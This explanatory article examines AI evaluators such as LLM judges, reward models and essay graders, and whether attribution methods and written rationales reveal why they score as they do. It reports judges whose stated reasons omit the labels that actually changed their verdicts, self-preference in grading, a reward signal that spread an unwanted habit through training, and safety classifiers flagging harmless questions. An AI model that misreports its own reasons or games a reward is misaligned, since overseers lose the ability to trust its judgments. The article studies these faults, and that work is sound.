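# Can explanation methods keep AI evaluation from becoming a black box?

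## What is an AI evaluator, and why would anyone need to explain one?

An AI evaluator is an AI system that scores, ranks or judges something else, such as another model's answer, a user's message or a pupil's essay. Companies and public bodies use evaluators for grading that people used to do, mostly because there is now more text than people can read. Most of these systems are large neural networks, and nobody can tell by inspecting the network why an essay got a four and not a five. Researchers in explainable AI propose leaving the evaluator as it is and producing an explanation of its score afterwards. How useful the explanation is depends partly on the kind of evaluator it describes.

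### The kinds of evaluator

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, prompted to grade text. The experiments in *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) use pairwise comparison. The judge receives a question and two candidate answers, and returns the number of the better one with a short reason. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) describes two other formats. In direct assessment, the judge rates a single answer on a numerical scale, and in rubric-based evaluation, it decides yes or no on separate criteria, such as whether the answer avoids commas.

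LLM judges are now common wherever developers compare models. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, say that human review of thousands of medical scenarios across several models would take too much time and money, and note that builders of medical benchmarks have turned to LLM judges, most often OpenAI's. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, point to hundreds of documented deployments in industry. A newer variant gives no written reasons, so an auditor can't check its judgments by reading them. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight of these "typed decision models", mostly language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each allowed answer and no text. The typical LLM judge of 2026 costs 37 times as much to run.

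A reward model takes in a prompt and a response and outputs one number. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes the usual design, in which a language model processes the prompt *x* and the response *y*, and a single linear layer with weights **W** converts the model's list of internal numbers at the last token, **h**, into the reward *r*(*x*, *y*) = **h** · **W**. The training data are pairs of responses, each labeled with the one people preferred. Under the usual Bradley–Terry loss, the model's probability that response 1 beats response 2 is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)), and training raises the preferred response's reward relative to the other's. Developers then use the scores to train other language models, as *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes.

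Safety classifiers label prompts or answers as harmful or harmless, and chat services use them as filters. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) studies two of these classifiers, Granite Guardian and Llama Guard. It illustrates their typical mistake with a cook whose question about how to cut the heads off some fish is labeled "harmful".

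Other evaluators score people. Massachusetts uses AI to grade the essays in its school tests, the MCAS. Under the guidance of the state's education department (DESE), *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*, an essay gets one mark for the development of ideas and one for the conventions of standard English, worth seven points in total for grades 3 to 5. Government Technology reported in 2026 that New Jersey has been moving away from having both a machine and a human score each piece of writing, and that the Dallas school district in Texas has challenged thousands of AI-generated essay scores over two years.

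### How a fault spreads

A fault in an AI evaluator affects every ranking, filter or trained model that relies on it, whereas a human grader's odd habit affects only the papers that person grades. The fault may also go unnoticed, because the evaluator is used where nobody had time to read everything.

The Massachusetts case shows how weak the remaining check can be. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a Boston.com story, reported that roughly 1,400 of 750,000 essays were scored wrongly, or one or two pupils in each of 145 districts. That is fewer than two in a thousand, too few to stand out in any average. According to a summary of the story, a teacher in Lowell caught the errors while looking at her pupils' preliminary results; one essay went from zero to six out of seven when she rated it again. The state blamed a temporary technical issue.

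The damage is harder to contain in training. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* describes how a reward signal meant to identify good answers in ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality accidentally favoured metaphors about mythical creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the signal. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, and employees saw the goblins again when they tested it. The goblins were harmless, but a reward that favoured flattery or false confidence could spread those habits in the same way, and they could be much harder to spot.

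### What is known to go wrong with LLM judges

Researchers have catalogued the faults of LLM judges more fully than those of other evaluators. The best known is sensitivity to the order in which two answers appear. When Lukassen and colleagues swapped the answers, two older judges changed 37 and 21 more verdicts per hundred than when they were sent the same prompt twice. Five judges from 2026 each changed at most 6 more. The effect still varies by judge and task. Across 21 judges, Norman and colleagues found that the share of wins for the first-placed answer differed from one half by between 0.002 and 0.192. For Claude Opus 4.6, the difference was only 0.004 on ordinary chat answers, but the same model showed one of the most visible position effects in *Tampered ML* (2026), where judges had to tell an original piece of machine-learning research from a version with a planted flaw.

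Evidence on length is more mixed. Ansari and colleagues found that each doubling of length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better among eight medical answers. But they did not manipulate length, and longer answers may contain more medical information. Studies that deliberately pad answers have found different results. Lukassen and colleagues' 2026 judges marked padded answers down. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found that three of five judges clearly preferred the longer text, GPT-4o had almost no preference, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter text. Soumik's largest effect came from formatting, an effect few people had looked for. Four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with markdown (headings, bullet points, bold type) to plain prose with the same content. On a small sample of 30 pairs, those four chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two human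 annotators chose it 57% of the time.

AI judges can also favor their own writing. Ansari and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians, then rank all the answers without being told which model wrote each one. For each answer, they compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank from the other seven. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because both ranks are for the same answer, its quality can't explain the difference. The physicians' own review is incomplete, so it isn't yet known which ranking is more accurate. Pombal and colleagues found self-preference even with criteria that a computer program can check. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, it moved models' scores by up to 10 points, which may be enough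 to reorder the leading models.

Some of this may be incompetence rather than favouritism. A model that misreads a hard problem when answering it will probably misread it again when grading, and so approve its own mistake. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes a stricter test, which compares the judge's approval of its own wrong answers with its approval of wrong answers from a similarly capable model. Incompetence and favouritism call for different repairs, but an auditor cannot tell them apart from the scores alone.

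### Faithful, plausible, useful

A post-hoc explanation accounts for a model's output in a separate step afterward, without changing the model. One common form is the attribution, which gives each part of the input (or each component of the model) a share of the score. Another is the rationale, a reason in ordinary language. The judge may write the rationale itself, and is sometimes prompted to do so before giving its verdict. A rationale written first is not strictly post hoc, but the same doubts apply to it.

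Three properties of an explanation are easy to confuse. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it reports what determined the output. *Plausibility* is how convincing people find it, whether or not it is faithful. *Usefulness* here means whether it helps an auditor find faults. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of an unfaithful explanation, in which a bank attributes a credit decision to "employment stability" even though the model does not use it.

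Cases involving LLM judges are rarely so clear. Suppose a judge compares two answers about how long cooked rice keeps in a fridge. Answer A takes 40 words, while Answer B takes 110 because it gives the same advice twice and adds pleasantries. The judge picks B and writes that it is "more thorough".

The reason is plausible, since B does look fuller at a glance. Checking whether it is faithful takes a counterfactual test, in which one thing in the input is changed and the judge is run again. Here, the test would be to cut the repetition from B, keep every fact, and see whether B still wins. If it loses, the verdict depended on length rather than thoroughness. Soumik's experiment ran a version of this test. In one set of pairs, the longer answer was a padded version of the shorter one, so a fair judge should have called a tie, but Llama 3.3 70B leaned towards the longer answer by 0.44 on a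 scale from −1 to 1. In another set, the shorter answer was a truncated version of the longer one, and all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. "More thorough" would accurately describe the winner only in the second set. Even there, it need not be the judge's actual reason, because a judge that rewarded only length would make the same choice. Choosing the complete answer is evidence that completeness counted only if the judge does not favor padding, as was the case with Claude Sonnet 4.

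Usefulness is separate from both. An auditor who reads "more thorough" once will probably accept it. One who collects a thousand such reasons may notice that "thorough" nearly always goes with the longer answer, start counting words, and find the fault even though the explanations were unfaithful. Conversely, an attribution that gave each of B's 110 words a tiny positive share might be perfectly faithful and still reveal no pattern to a human reader.

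### Who is asking, and what they can get

An explanation that helps the engineer who built an evaluator may be useless to a pupil whose work the evaluator graded. Martens and colleagues list developers, managers, regulators, auditors and the people affected among those who want explanations, and argue that what makes an explanation good differs between these groups. The groups also differ in what they can check.

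| Reader | Typical question | What they can usually obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the evaluator | Why does it make this error, and what should we change? | Weights, and as many queries as they like |
| Internal auditor at a company that uses it | Is it fit for this use? | Weights if the company built or downloaded it; only queries if it rents it |
| Outside auditor or regulator | Do the company's claims hold? | Whatever the company grants or the law compels |
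| Person affected | Why did I get this score, and is it wrong? | One output, perhaps with a reason |

A reader who has only the evaluator's outputs can compare a score with their own opinion of the work, as the teacher in Lowell did. With many outputs, they can also look for patterns, but they cannot run the rice test.

Repeated queries make that test possible, along with every experiment on order and padding above. They also allow some attribution methods, such as LIME, which reruns the model on many altered copies of a text to estimate which words mattered. Queries show how the output changes with the input. Lukassen and colleagues caution that their own results show only this, not why the output changes.

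Anyone with access to a judge's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, can look at its activations, the numbers the network computes on its way to a verdict. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) used a simple linear classifier on a judge's activations just before its verdict to predict whether swapping the two answers would reverse that verdict. The classifier did better than predictors that did not use activations. Its warning is useful because, across four judges, verdicts matched the reference answer in 60% to 69% of the pairs where order made no difference, but in 47% to 51% of those where it did. Users who rent a closed model through its maker's interface cannot see its activations.

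### Two positions

An explanation can give the reason for a judgment, which a score alone leaves out. Gajcin and colleagues, at IBM Research, argue that LLM judges apply vague criteria such as "harmfulness", and carry norms from their training data that can go unnoticed until somebody looks for them. In one of their examples, a user asks how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft. From the label "harmful" alone, the operator can't tell what to fix. The explanation *harmful because of a request to make a weapon, despite the video-game context* suggests that the criterion is too broad and should exempt fiction. A defender of explanations can add that behavioural tests only catch the cues that someone has thought of testing, and presumably nobody had a test for goblins. If explanations can suggest cues that nobody had considered, they are useful even if they are sometimes wrong.

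Sceptics answer that an explanation is itself an output that nobody has verified. Martens and colleagues find it ironic that the field responds to a complex model by adding another layer of complex methods, and they warn that this can create an illusion of accountability. The same attribution method, run twice with different random seeds, may identify different features as important. When several explanations fit one decision, the party that supplies them can choose the most flattering. The IBM method also raises this worry. One language model proposes the concepts, LIME identifies the influential words, and a further prompt to a language model checks whether the words support the concepts, so someone who distrusts the original verdict has reason to distrust the explanation too. Sceptics can also point out that researchers found the biases above by swapping, padding and comparing answers,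 without relying on any explanation.

The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Gajcin and colleagues consider language models' explanations of their own decisions persuasive but unreliable, and Marioriyad and colleagues found that judges' explanations seldom mention an irrelevant label that changed the verdict. The two sides still disagree about whether an explanation can be easier to check than the score it explains. Some clearly are, because anyone with query access can test a claim like "The words *cut off* made this prompt harmful" in a minute by rewording the question about the fish. "More thorough" has to be turned into a testable claim first, and a person who received only a score and a sentence cannot test either one.

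## How do attribution methods work, and how is their faithfulness tested?

In most texts, the parts interact in their effect on the score, so there can be several correct ways to divide the score among them. An attribution's shares would be easy to work out if each part affected the score independently.

A hypothetical judge scores answers out of ten based on only three traits: whether the answer is correct (C), long (L) and confident in tone (T). An auditor writes all eight versions of an answer and gets these scores.

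| Traits present | none | C | L | T | C, L | C, T | L, T | C, L, T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The answer under review has all three traits and scores 9. The auditor can measure how much its length contributed by shortening it, which lowers the score to 5, so length contributed 4 points. The auditor can also lengthen the version that has none of the traits, which raises the score from 2 to 4, so length contributed 2 points. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because length and confidence reinforce each other. A confident tone adds nothing to the score of a short answer, correct or not, but adds 3 points to the score of a long wrong one.

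### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for splitting a joint payoff among players, averages a trait's effect over all possible starting points. It adds the traits one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with the change in score when it is added. Three traits have six possible orders. Length comes first in two of them and adds 2 points each time. It comes second after correctness once, adding 2, and second after confidence once, adding 5. It comes last in the other two and adds 4 each time. Its Shapley value is the average, (2 + 2 + 2 + 5 + 4 + 4) / 6, or about 3.17.

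For *n* traits, with *v*(*S*) as the score of the version that has the traits in the set *S*, the general formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of traits that leaves out trait *i*. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the traits in *S* come before *i*, and the second is what *i* adds to *S*.

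| Trait | Added to the version with none | Removed from the full answer | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| Long | 2 | 4 | 3.17 |
| Confident | 0 | 2 | 1.17 |
| Sum | 5 | 8 | 7 |

Each column ranks the traits differently. Correctness ranks highest in the first column and length in the other two, and the removal column ties correctness with confidence. An auditor who wants to know whether this answer would have scored as well without its length needs the removal column. Someone who wants to know which single improvement would most help a poor answer needs the first. Few auditors would think to ask for the Shapley column, which gives each trait's average effect over all the orders in which the answer could have been assembled.

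Shapley values are appealing because they add up to the total change being explained. Here they sum to 7, the difference between the bare version's 2 and the full answer's 9, while the other two columns do not. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on this property. They showed that, among explanations that give every feature one number and add the numbers together, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The shares must add up to the model's output, an absent feature must get nothing, and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that feature's share must not fall.

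The formula needs the score of every combination of words, and a 110-word answer has about 10³³ combinations, since each word can be in or out. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP therefore scores only a sample of these versions and estimates each word's share by weighted regression, with the fit constrained to match the scores of the empty and full versions.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is slightly older and also uses regression. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it to explain a single prediction of any classifier by describing how the classifier behaves close to that input. The method would work as follows for the safety classifier that labels a question about cutting the heads off fish "harmful".

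1. List the words of the question, and treat each as a switch that is on or off.
2. Make many copies of the question, each with a random selection of words switched off.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of "harmful".
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance *D* from the original, exp(−*D*²/σ²), where σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from at most *K* words. The coefficients of those words are the explanation.

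With three traits there are eight versions, so LIME's coefficients can be calculated exactly. If all eight count equally, the coefficients are 2.75 for correctness, 3.25 for length and 1.25 for confidence. If every missing trait halves a version's weight, they become 2.56, 3.56 and 1.56. As the neighbourhood narrows, the coefficients approach the values in the removal column, so the user's choice of σ partly decides what the method measures. The equal-weight fit predicts 8.75 for the full answer, which scores 9. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights are a matter of judgement and that, with the usual choices, the shares need not add up.

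Ribeiro and colleagues concede that no linear model will be faithful where the classifier is highly nonlinear even close to the input, and suggest reporting how well the linear model fits. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies further sources of uncertainty in fitting LIME. The random copies are one reason two runs can disagree, as Martens and colleagues warned.

Still, LIME can find real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of unseen posts right. LIME showed that one of its predictions rested on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the headers of the posts. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Nobody could have seen this fault from the accuracy figure, but anyone could check LIME's explanation by counting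 the word in the training data.

For an LLM judge, attribution methods usually explain the log probability of the verdict token, such as "A" or "B" (a token is a word or piece of a word). Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* notes that some closed models withhold these probabilities, so the user notices a change only when the verdict flips, and that Shapley values take at least a couple of hundred calls per explanation. When a judge writes its reasons before its verdict, the standard procedure also misses any effect the judged answer had on the verdict through those reasons, because it explains one output token at a time and holds the earlier ones fixed.

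### Gradients and integrated gradients

LIME and SHAP only need to query the model, while gradient methods need its weights but are much faster. The gradient of a score measures how quickly the score would change if an input changed slightly. One backward pass through the network, the same kind used in training, computes the gradient for every input at once. Because words are not numbers, these methods take the gradient with respect to each word's embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to represent it, and combine the results into one number per word.

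A plain gradient can miss an influence that has levelled off. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point per 100 words up to 300 words, and nothing after that. The gradient with respect to length is zero for a 600-word answer, because adding or removing one word doesn't change the score, even though length contributed 3 points.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, avoids this by looking at the whole route to the input. The user picks a baseline *x*′ that stands for "no information". The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input *x*, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

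IGᵢ(*x*) = (*xᵢ* − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*xᵢ* dα

In the length example, with a baseline of zero words, the slope is 1 point per 100 words for the first half of the route and zero for the second. The average slope is half a point per 100 words, which gives 3 points over 600 words. The shares again sum to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's score, a property called completeness. In practice, the integral is approximated by a sum. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) report in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* that 20 to 300 steps bring the sum within 5% of the integral. They describe the choice of baseline as an open question. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an embedding made of zeros. No word has that embedding, so the route runs through inputs that did not appear in the model's training data.

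### What it means to remove a word

All three methods compare the text with a version that is missing some part, but a language model has no setting for "missing", so someone has to decide what goes in the gap. Deleting the word "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence. Deleting any word also shortens the text, so if a judge gives longer texts higher scores, every word gets a little credit for adding length. Substituting another word keeps the length but changes what the attribution measures. In an example that Mindful Modeler discusses, other place names replace the original one, so the attribution shows whether that particular place mattered, not whether naming a place did.

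The choice can change the ranking even when the judge, the answer and the formula stay the same. In the three-trait example, "not confident" meant neutral. If the auditor takes it to mean hedging instead, and the judge marks hedged versions 2 points lower than neutral ones, the four versions without T score 0, 3, 2 and 5, while the four with T keep their scores. Correctness keeps its Shapley value of 2.67 and length its 3.17, but confidence rises from 1.17 to 3.17, which moves it from last place to a tie for first with length.

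Competing versions of SHAP differ in what they substitute for a removed feature. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by this choice and also tests eight of them with human reviewers. The simplest version uses a fixed reference value. The marginal version draws replacement values at random from the data, ignoring the remaining features, so it can create combinations that never occur. The conditional version draws only values that fit the remaining features, which avoids impossible inputs but can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. For example, if correct answers tend to be long, a judge that looks only at length will seem to reward correctness under the conditional version, because knowing that an answer is correct raises its expected length.

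Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the conditional way, then made it computable by assuming that features are independent, which turns it into the marginal version. Their uniqueness theorem fixes how to share out the scores of the combinations only once somebody has decided what those scores are. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) likewise points out that there are many Shapley values despite the uniqueness result, and that they differ in how they use the model, the training data and the context of the explanation.

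Correlated features also cause problems in practice. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino generated data with 50 features whose true importance they knew, trained four kinds of model on it, and ranked the features with SHAP, LIME and two other methods. When the features were independent, the rankings nearly matched the true ones. When the features were mildly correlated (0.20 was typical), the median rank correlation with the truth fell to between about 0.3 and 0.8, and the rank correlation was negative in some of the 500 runs. The models may account for part of that drop. The rankings were scored against the formula that produced the data, but a model trained on correlated features may rely on them in different proportions than the formula does, and an attribution that accurately reflected this would still have scored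 lower.

The same caution applies to the complaint in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients all give importance to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical link to the target. For example, an automated essay grader might subtract the words in page headers from its word count. Header words reveal nothing about an essay's quality, but the grader does use them. An auditor would want to know that, but would be wrong to conclude that headers have something to do with good writing.

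### The disagreement problem

Different attribution methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use these tools at work. Almost all of them (22) almost always ran more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The interviewees said methods disagreed when the most important features differed, were ranked differently, or pushed the prediction in opposite directions. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

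The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets. The text model sorted news sentences by topic, and for each sentence they took the 11 words that each method ranked highest, about a quarter of the sentence. Rank agreement, the share of those 11 places in which two methods put the same word, was below 0.1 for most pairs. This measure is strict, since two methods that pick the same 11 words in a different order can score zero. On a looser measure, which counts shared words regardless of order, plain gradients and gradients multiplied by the input, two closely related methods, reached 0.61, compared with about 0.25 by chance. Disagreement is not inevitable, since LIME and Kernel SHAP scored 0.95 on the looser measure for images when both used the same large patches. Methods disagreed more on text than on tables of data, and Krishna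 and colleagues suspect that the number of features is the cause. If so, disagreement would also be a problem when explaining a model that judges long answers.

The three-trait example suggests that the methods may disagree because they answer different questions, but people seldom choose between them on that basis. When Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations, a third of the reasons they gave for preferring one concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that the explanation fitted their intuition better. Relying on intuition is worrying in an audit because a reviewer who keeps the explanation that matches expectations is selecting for plausibility, and will tend to discard the one that reveals an unexpected fault.

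*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. Greater agreement doesn't show that the explanation is right, and this approach doesn't help with an evaluator that already exists. Attributions may also differ between models trained for the same purpose. *Signal or noise?* compared networks that classify heart recordings, trained on the same data for the same task from different random starting points. All performed well, but their attributions had a correlation of only 0.52, probably because the networks had learned different internal representations. If so, an explanation of a reward model may no longer apply after the model is retrained.

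### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a broad class of models, using attributions from SHAP or integrated gradients to predict how the score would respond to a change in the input is not guaranteed to work better than guessing. This includes predicting whether a longer answer would score higher or lower, or whether length affects the score at all near this answer.

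The proof applies to any method that satisfies completeness and linearity, as SHAP and integrated gradients do. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the same attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. The proof also assumes that the feature can vary over a continuous range around its present value, and that the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with a piecewise linear function outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

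Two invented judges that score answers only by length show why the result holds. Both give a 200-word answer a 7, and both give the baseline answers an average of 5. Because length is the only feature, completeness assigns it the whole difference, +2, for both judges. But around 200 words, the first judge's score rises with length and the second's falls. Their averages can still match because their scores also differ on much shorter or longer answers. So a pupil who reads "length: +2" cannot tell whether to write more or less. The general proof works the same way for any two behaviours a reader might want to tell apart, keeping each behaviour near the input and adjusting the model far from it until the attributions match.

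The theorem applies to any rule that uses attributions to decide whether a model has a given behaviour. The rule's sensitivity is the rate at which it detects the behaviour when it is present, and its specificity is the rate at which it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent, each taken for the model for which that rate is lowest. The theorem shows that specificity is at most 1 − sensitivity, a bound that a coin toss already reaches.

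This result describes the worst case, and a particular trained evaluator may behave much better than the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, with ten networks for each dataset, none of which was a language model. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images.

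The theorems don't rule out every use of attributions. Attributions of a linear model describe it exactly. A plain gradient shows how the score responds to a small enough change, as in the example of the two judges, where the slope at 200 words is positive for one and negative for the other. The theorems also don't show that Shapley values are wrong as the averages they are defined to be. And they assume features that can take more than a few values, so they cover integrated gradients on word embeddings but not, as stated, a SHAP explanation in which each word is either in or out. But the three-trait example has the same gap on a small scale, since confidence has a share of 1.17 even though adding it to the bare answer does not change the score.

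The theorems also do not rule out the direct approach of changing the input and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that checking ten features for small influences, with no false alarms and more than a 90% chance of catching a real one, takes roughly 20,000 runs of a model whose output cannot change too abruptly. For an LLM judge, that many runs would take a lot of compute. The number is high because the check covers a whole range of possible changes, so an auditor testing one specific edit needs far fewer runs.

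### Testing an attribution

Nobody knows for certain which parts of an input a large neural network used, so researchers test attributions indirectly. The most common tests are deletion and insertion. In a deletion test, the researcher removes words from the input, starting with those the attribution ranks as most important, and records how fast the model's output score changes. If the attribution is faithful, the score should fall sharply early on, so the area under the curve of scores should be small. An insertion test starts with an empty text and restores the words in the same order, so a faithful attribution should make the score rise early.

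For the three-trait judge, the deletion and insertion tests favor different rankings. The Shapley ranking is length, correctness, confidence, and deleting traits in that order gives scores of 9, 5, 2 and 2. The ranking by what each trait adds to the bare version begins with correctness, and deleting in that order gives 9, 7, 2 and 2. The Shapley ranking wins the deletion test because the score falls faster. On insertion, the Shapley order gives 2, 4, 7 and 9, while the other order gives 2, 5, 7 and 9 and wins because the score rises faster. Each test favors the ranking that more closely matches what the test measures. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found a similar trade-off on real data, where the versions of SHAP that did well on insertion were generally not those that did well on deletion.

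Deleting words also produces text unlike anything the model saw in training. If a judge marks down an answer with a third of its words gone, it may be reacting to the broken grammar. Such a test favors LIME and SHAP, because they compute their attributions by deleting words. If deletion mismeasures a word's importance, the attributions and the test would share the error, and the test would not reveal it.

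Another kind of test checks whether an explanation depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and compared the explanations before and after. They did this for all layers at once, cumulatively layer by layer, and for single layers separately. Random weights erase what the network learned, so an explanation of what it learned should change. A second version of the test trains the network on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), methods such as Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which highlight parts of an image, had done well on other measures but were independent of both the weights and the training data, so their convincing pictures could not help anyone debug a model.

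Anyone with a reward model's weights can run this check with little compute by randomising only the final layer and explaining the score again. If the new explanation highlights the same words, it describes the text rather than the reward. Integrated gradients passed a similar test on images in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021). Randomising the last layer alone reduced the rank correlation between the old and new explanations to nearly zero.

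Passing proves little, however, because a method that returned fresh random numbers each time would also pass. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the data, so failing may also prove less than it seemed to. Guided Backpropagation passed too when tested on images built to contain two objects, only one of which determined the label.

The counterfactual test, used in the cooked-rice example, most directly checks what an auditor cares about, which is whether a feature changes the score. If an attribution indicates that headings raised the score, the auditor removes the headings and reruns the judge. Bilodeau and colleagues used this test as their standard of truth. They made 20 copies of each input, varying one feature, and checked whether the output went up or down. Cickovic and Serafino also recommend "what if" variations as a way to go beyond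 attribution.

The auditor should also run the unedited text twice, because a judge's verdict can change even when the text doesn't. The test can miss a cue that has a substitute. Suppose a judge gives a single bonus to answers with headings or bullet points. If an answer has both, removing either one changes nothing, so testing them separately would suggest that neither matters. The auditor would have to remove both together to find the bonus. A Shapley value would divide the bonus between them, so in this case attribution is a better guide to which cues to test.

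Simulatability tests whether explanations help people predict a model's output. Observers see some explanations, then predict the output on new inputs, and the researcher compares their predictions with those of observers who saw no explanations. If the explanations improve the predictions, observers have learned something true about the model. The result depends on which inputs the researcher picks. With the three-trait judge, an observer can predict the score of each version by adding up shares. The removal figures give the exact score for every version that lacks just one trait, and the figures for adding a trait to the bare version are exact for every version that has just one. The Shapley values are exact only for the full and bare versions. Across all eight versions, each of the three sets of figures has a total error of 5 points, but a researcher could make any of them look best by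 choosing which versions to test.

### A test that rewarded random numbers

A recent result shows how a faithfulness test can go wrong without anybody noticing. Researchers had developed two softer tests, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, to avoid the broken text that deleting words produces. Each word's attribution, a number between 0 and 1, is used as the probability of keeping that word. The test blanks the embeddings of the other words and measures how much the model's output changes. Soft-NS checks sufficiency. If the high-scoring words are the ones that matter, keeping them should leave the output close to the original. Soft-NC removes the high-scoring words instead, which should change the output a lot.

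Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that methods assigning higher scores keep more words. A method that gave every word a score of 0.99 would keep nearly the whole text, leave the output almost unchanged and get an excellent Soft-NS, even though it hadn't distinguished one word from another.

On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, integrated gradients kept 18 words on average and scored 0.089. A baseline of random numbers kept 80 words and scored 0.132, the second-best result among eight methods. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, scored best at 0.138 and kept 62 words. Without the random baseline, a researcher could have published the ranking without realizing that random numbers would outscore most of the methods in it.

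They fix this by having every method keep the same expected share of words. To do so, they raise each method's scores to whatever power brings the average to a chosen level, and they repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95%. With this change, integrated gradients beat random numbers on the film reviews, both with Llama and with a second model, Mistral. Averaged over five datasets, random numbers came last on sufficiency for both models.

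Even after the correction, random numbers had a higher average on the removal test than three of the established methods on one model and two on the other. Grad-ELLM had the highest average on both models, but its inventors designed the test. On the sufficiency test, no method led clearly, and most beat random numbers only when the test kept more than half the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods put the top words in the wrong order or the model needs the surrounding text to make sense of them. Their test also still blanks embeddings, so the model reads input that no person would write.

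## Do the reasons an AI judge writes reveal what moved its verdict?

Attribution methods need many extra runs or access to the model's weights, whereas an LLM judge can write out its reasons in a few more words that anyone can read. But a reader can't tell from the reason alone whether it is faithful, because nobody knows what caused the verdict. Experimenters address this by introducing a known cause themselves.

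### Swapping the labels

Marioriyad and colleagues used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from ELI5, a dataset built from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. They gave each text an invented label, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, and asked the judge to pick the better text and give a short reason. Then they swapped the two labels and asked again. Only the labels change in this counterfactual test, so if the verdict follows a label, the label caused it, and a faithful reason would mention it.

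The experiment covered six judges and six kinds of label: the text's date, its source (a human, an expert, an LLM or unknown), and its author's education, age, gender and ethnicity. The table gives some of the results for the stories. The first number in each cell is the shift, which is how many percentage points more often the judge chose the first story when it, rather than the other story, had the favoured label. The second is the share of reasons that mentioned the label.

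| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Human over LLM | Educated over uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 / 0% | 25 / 0% | 65 / 1.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 / 0% | 45 / 1.5% | 35 / 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 / 5% | 25 / 0% | 74 / 13% |
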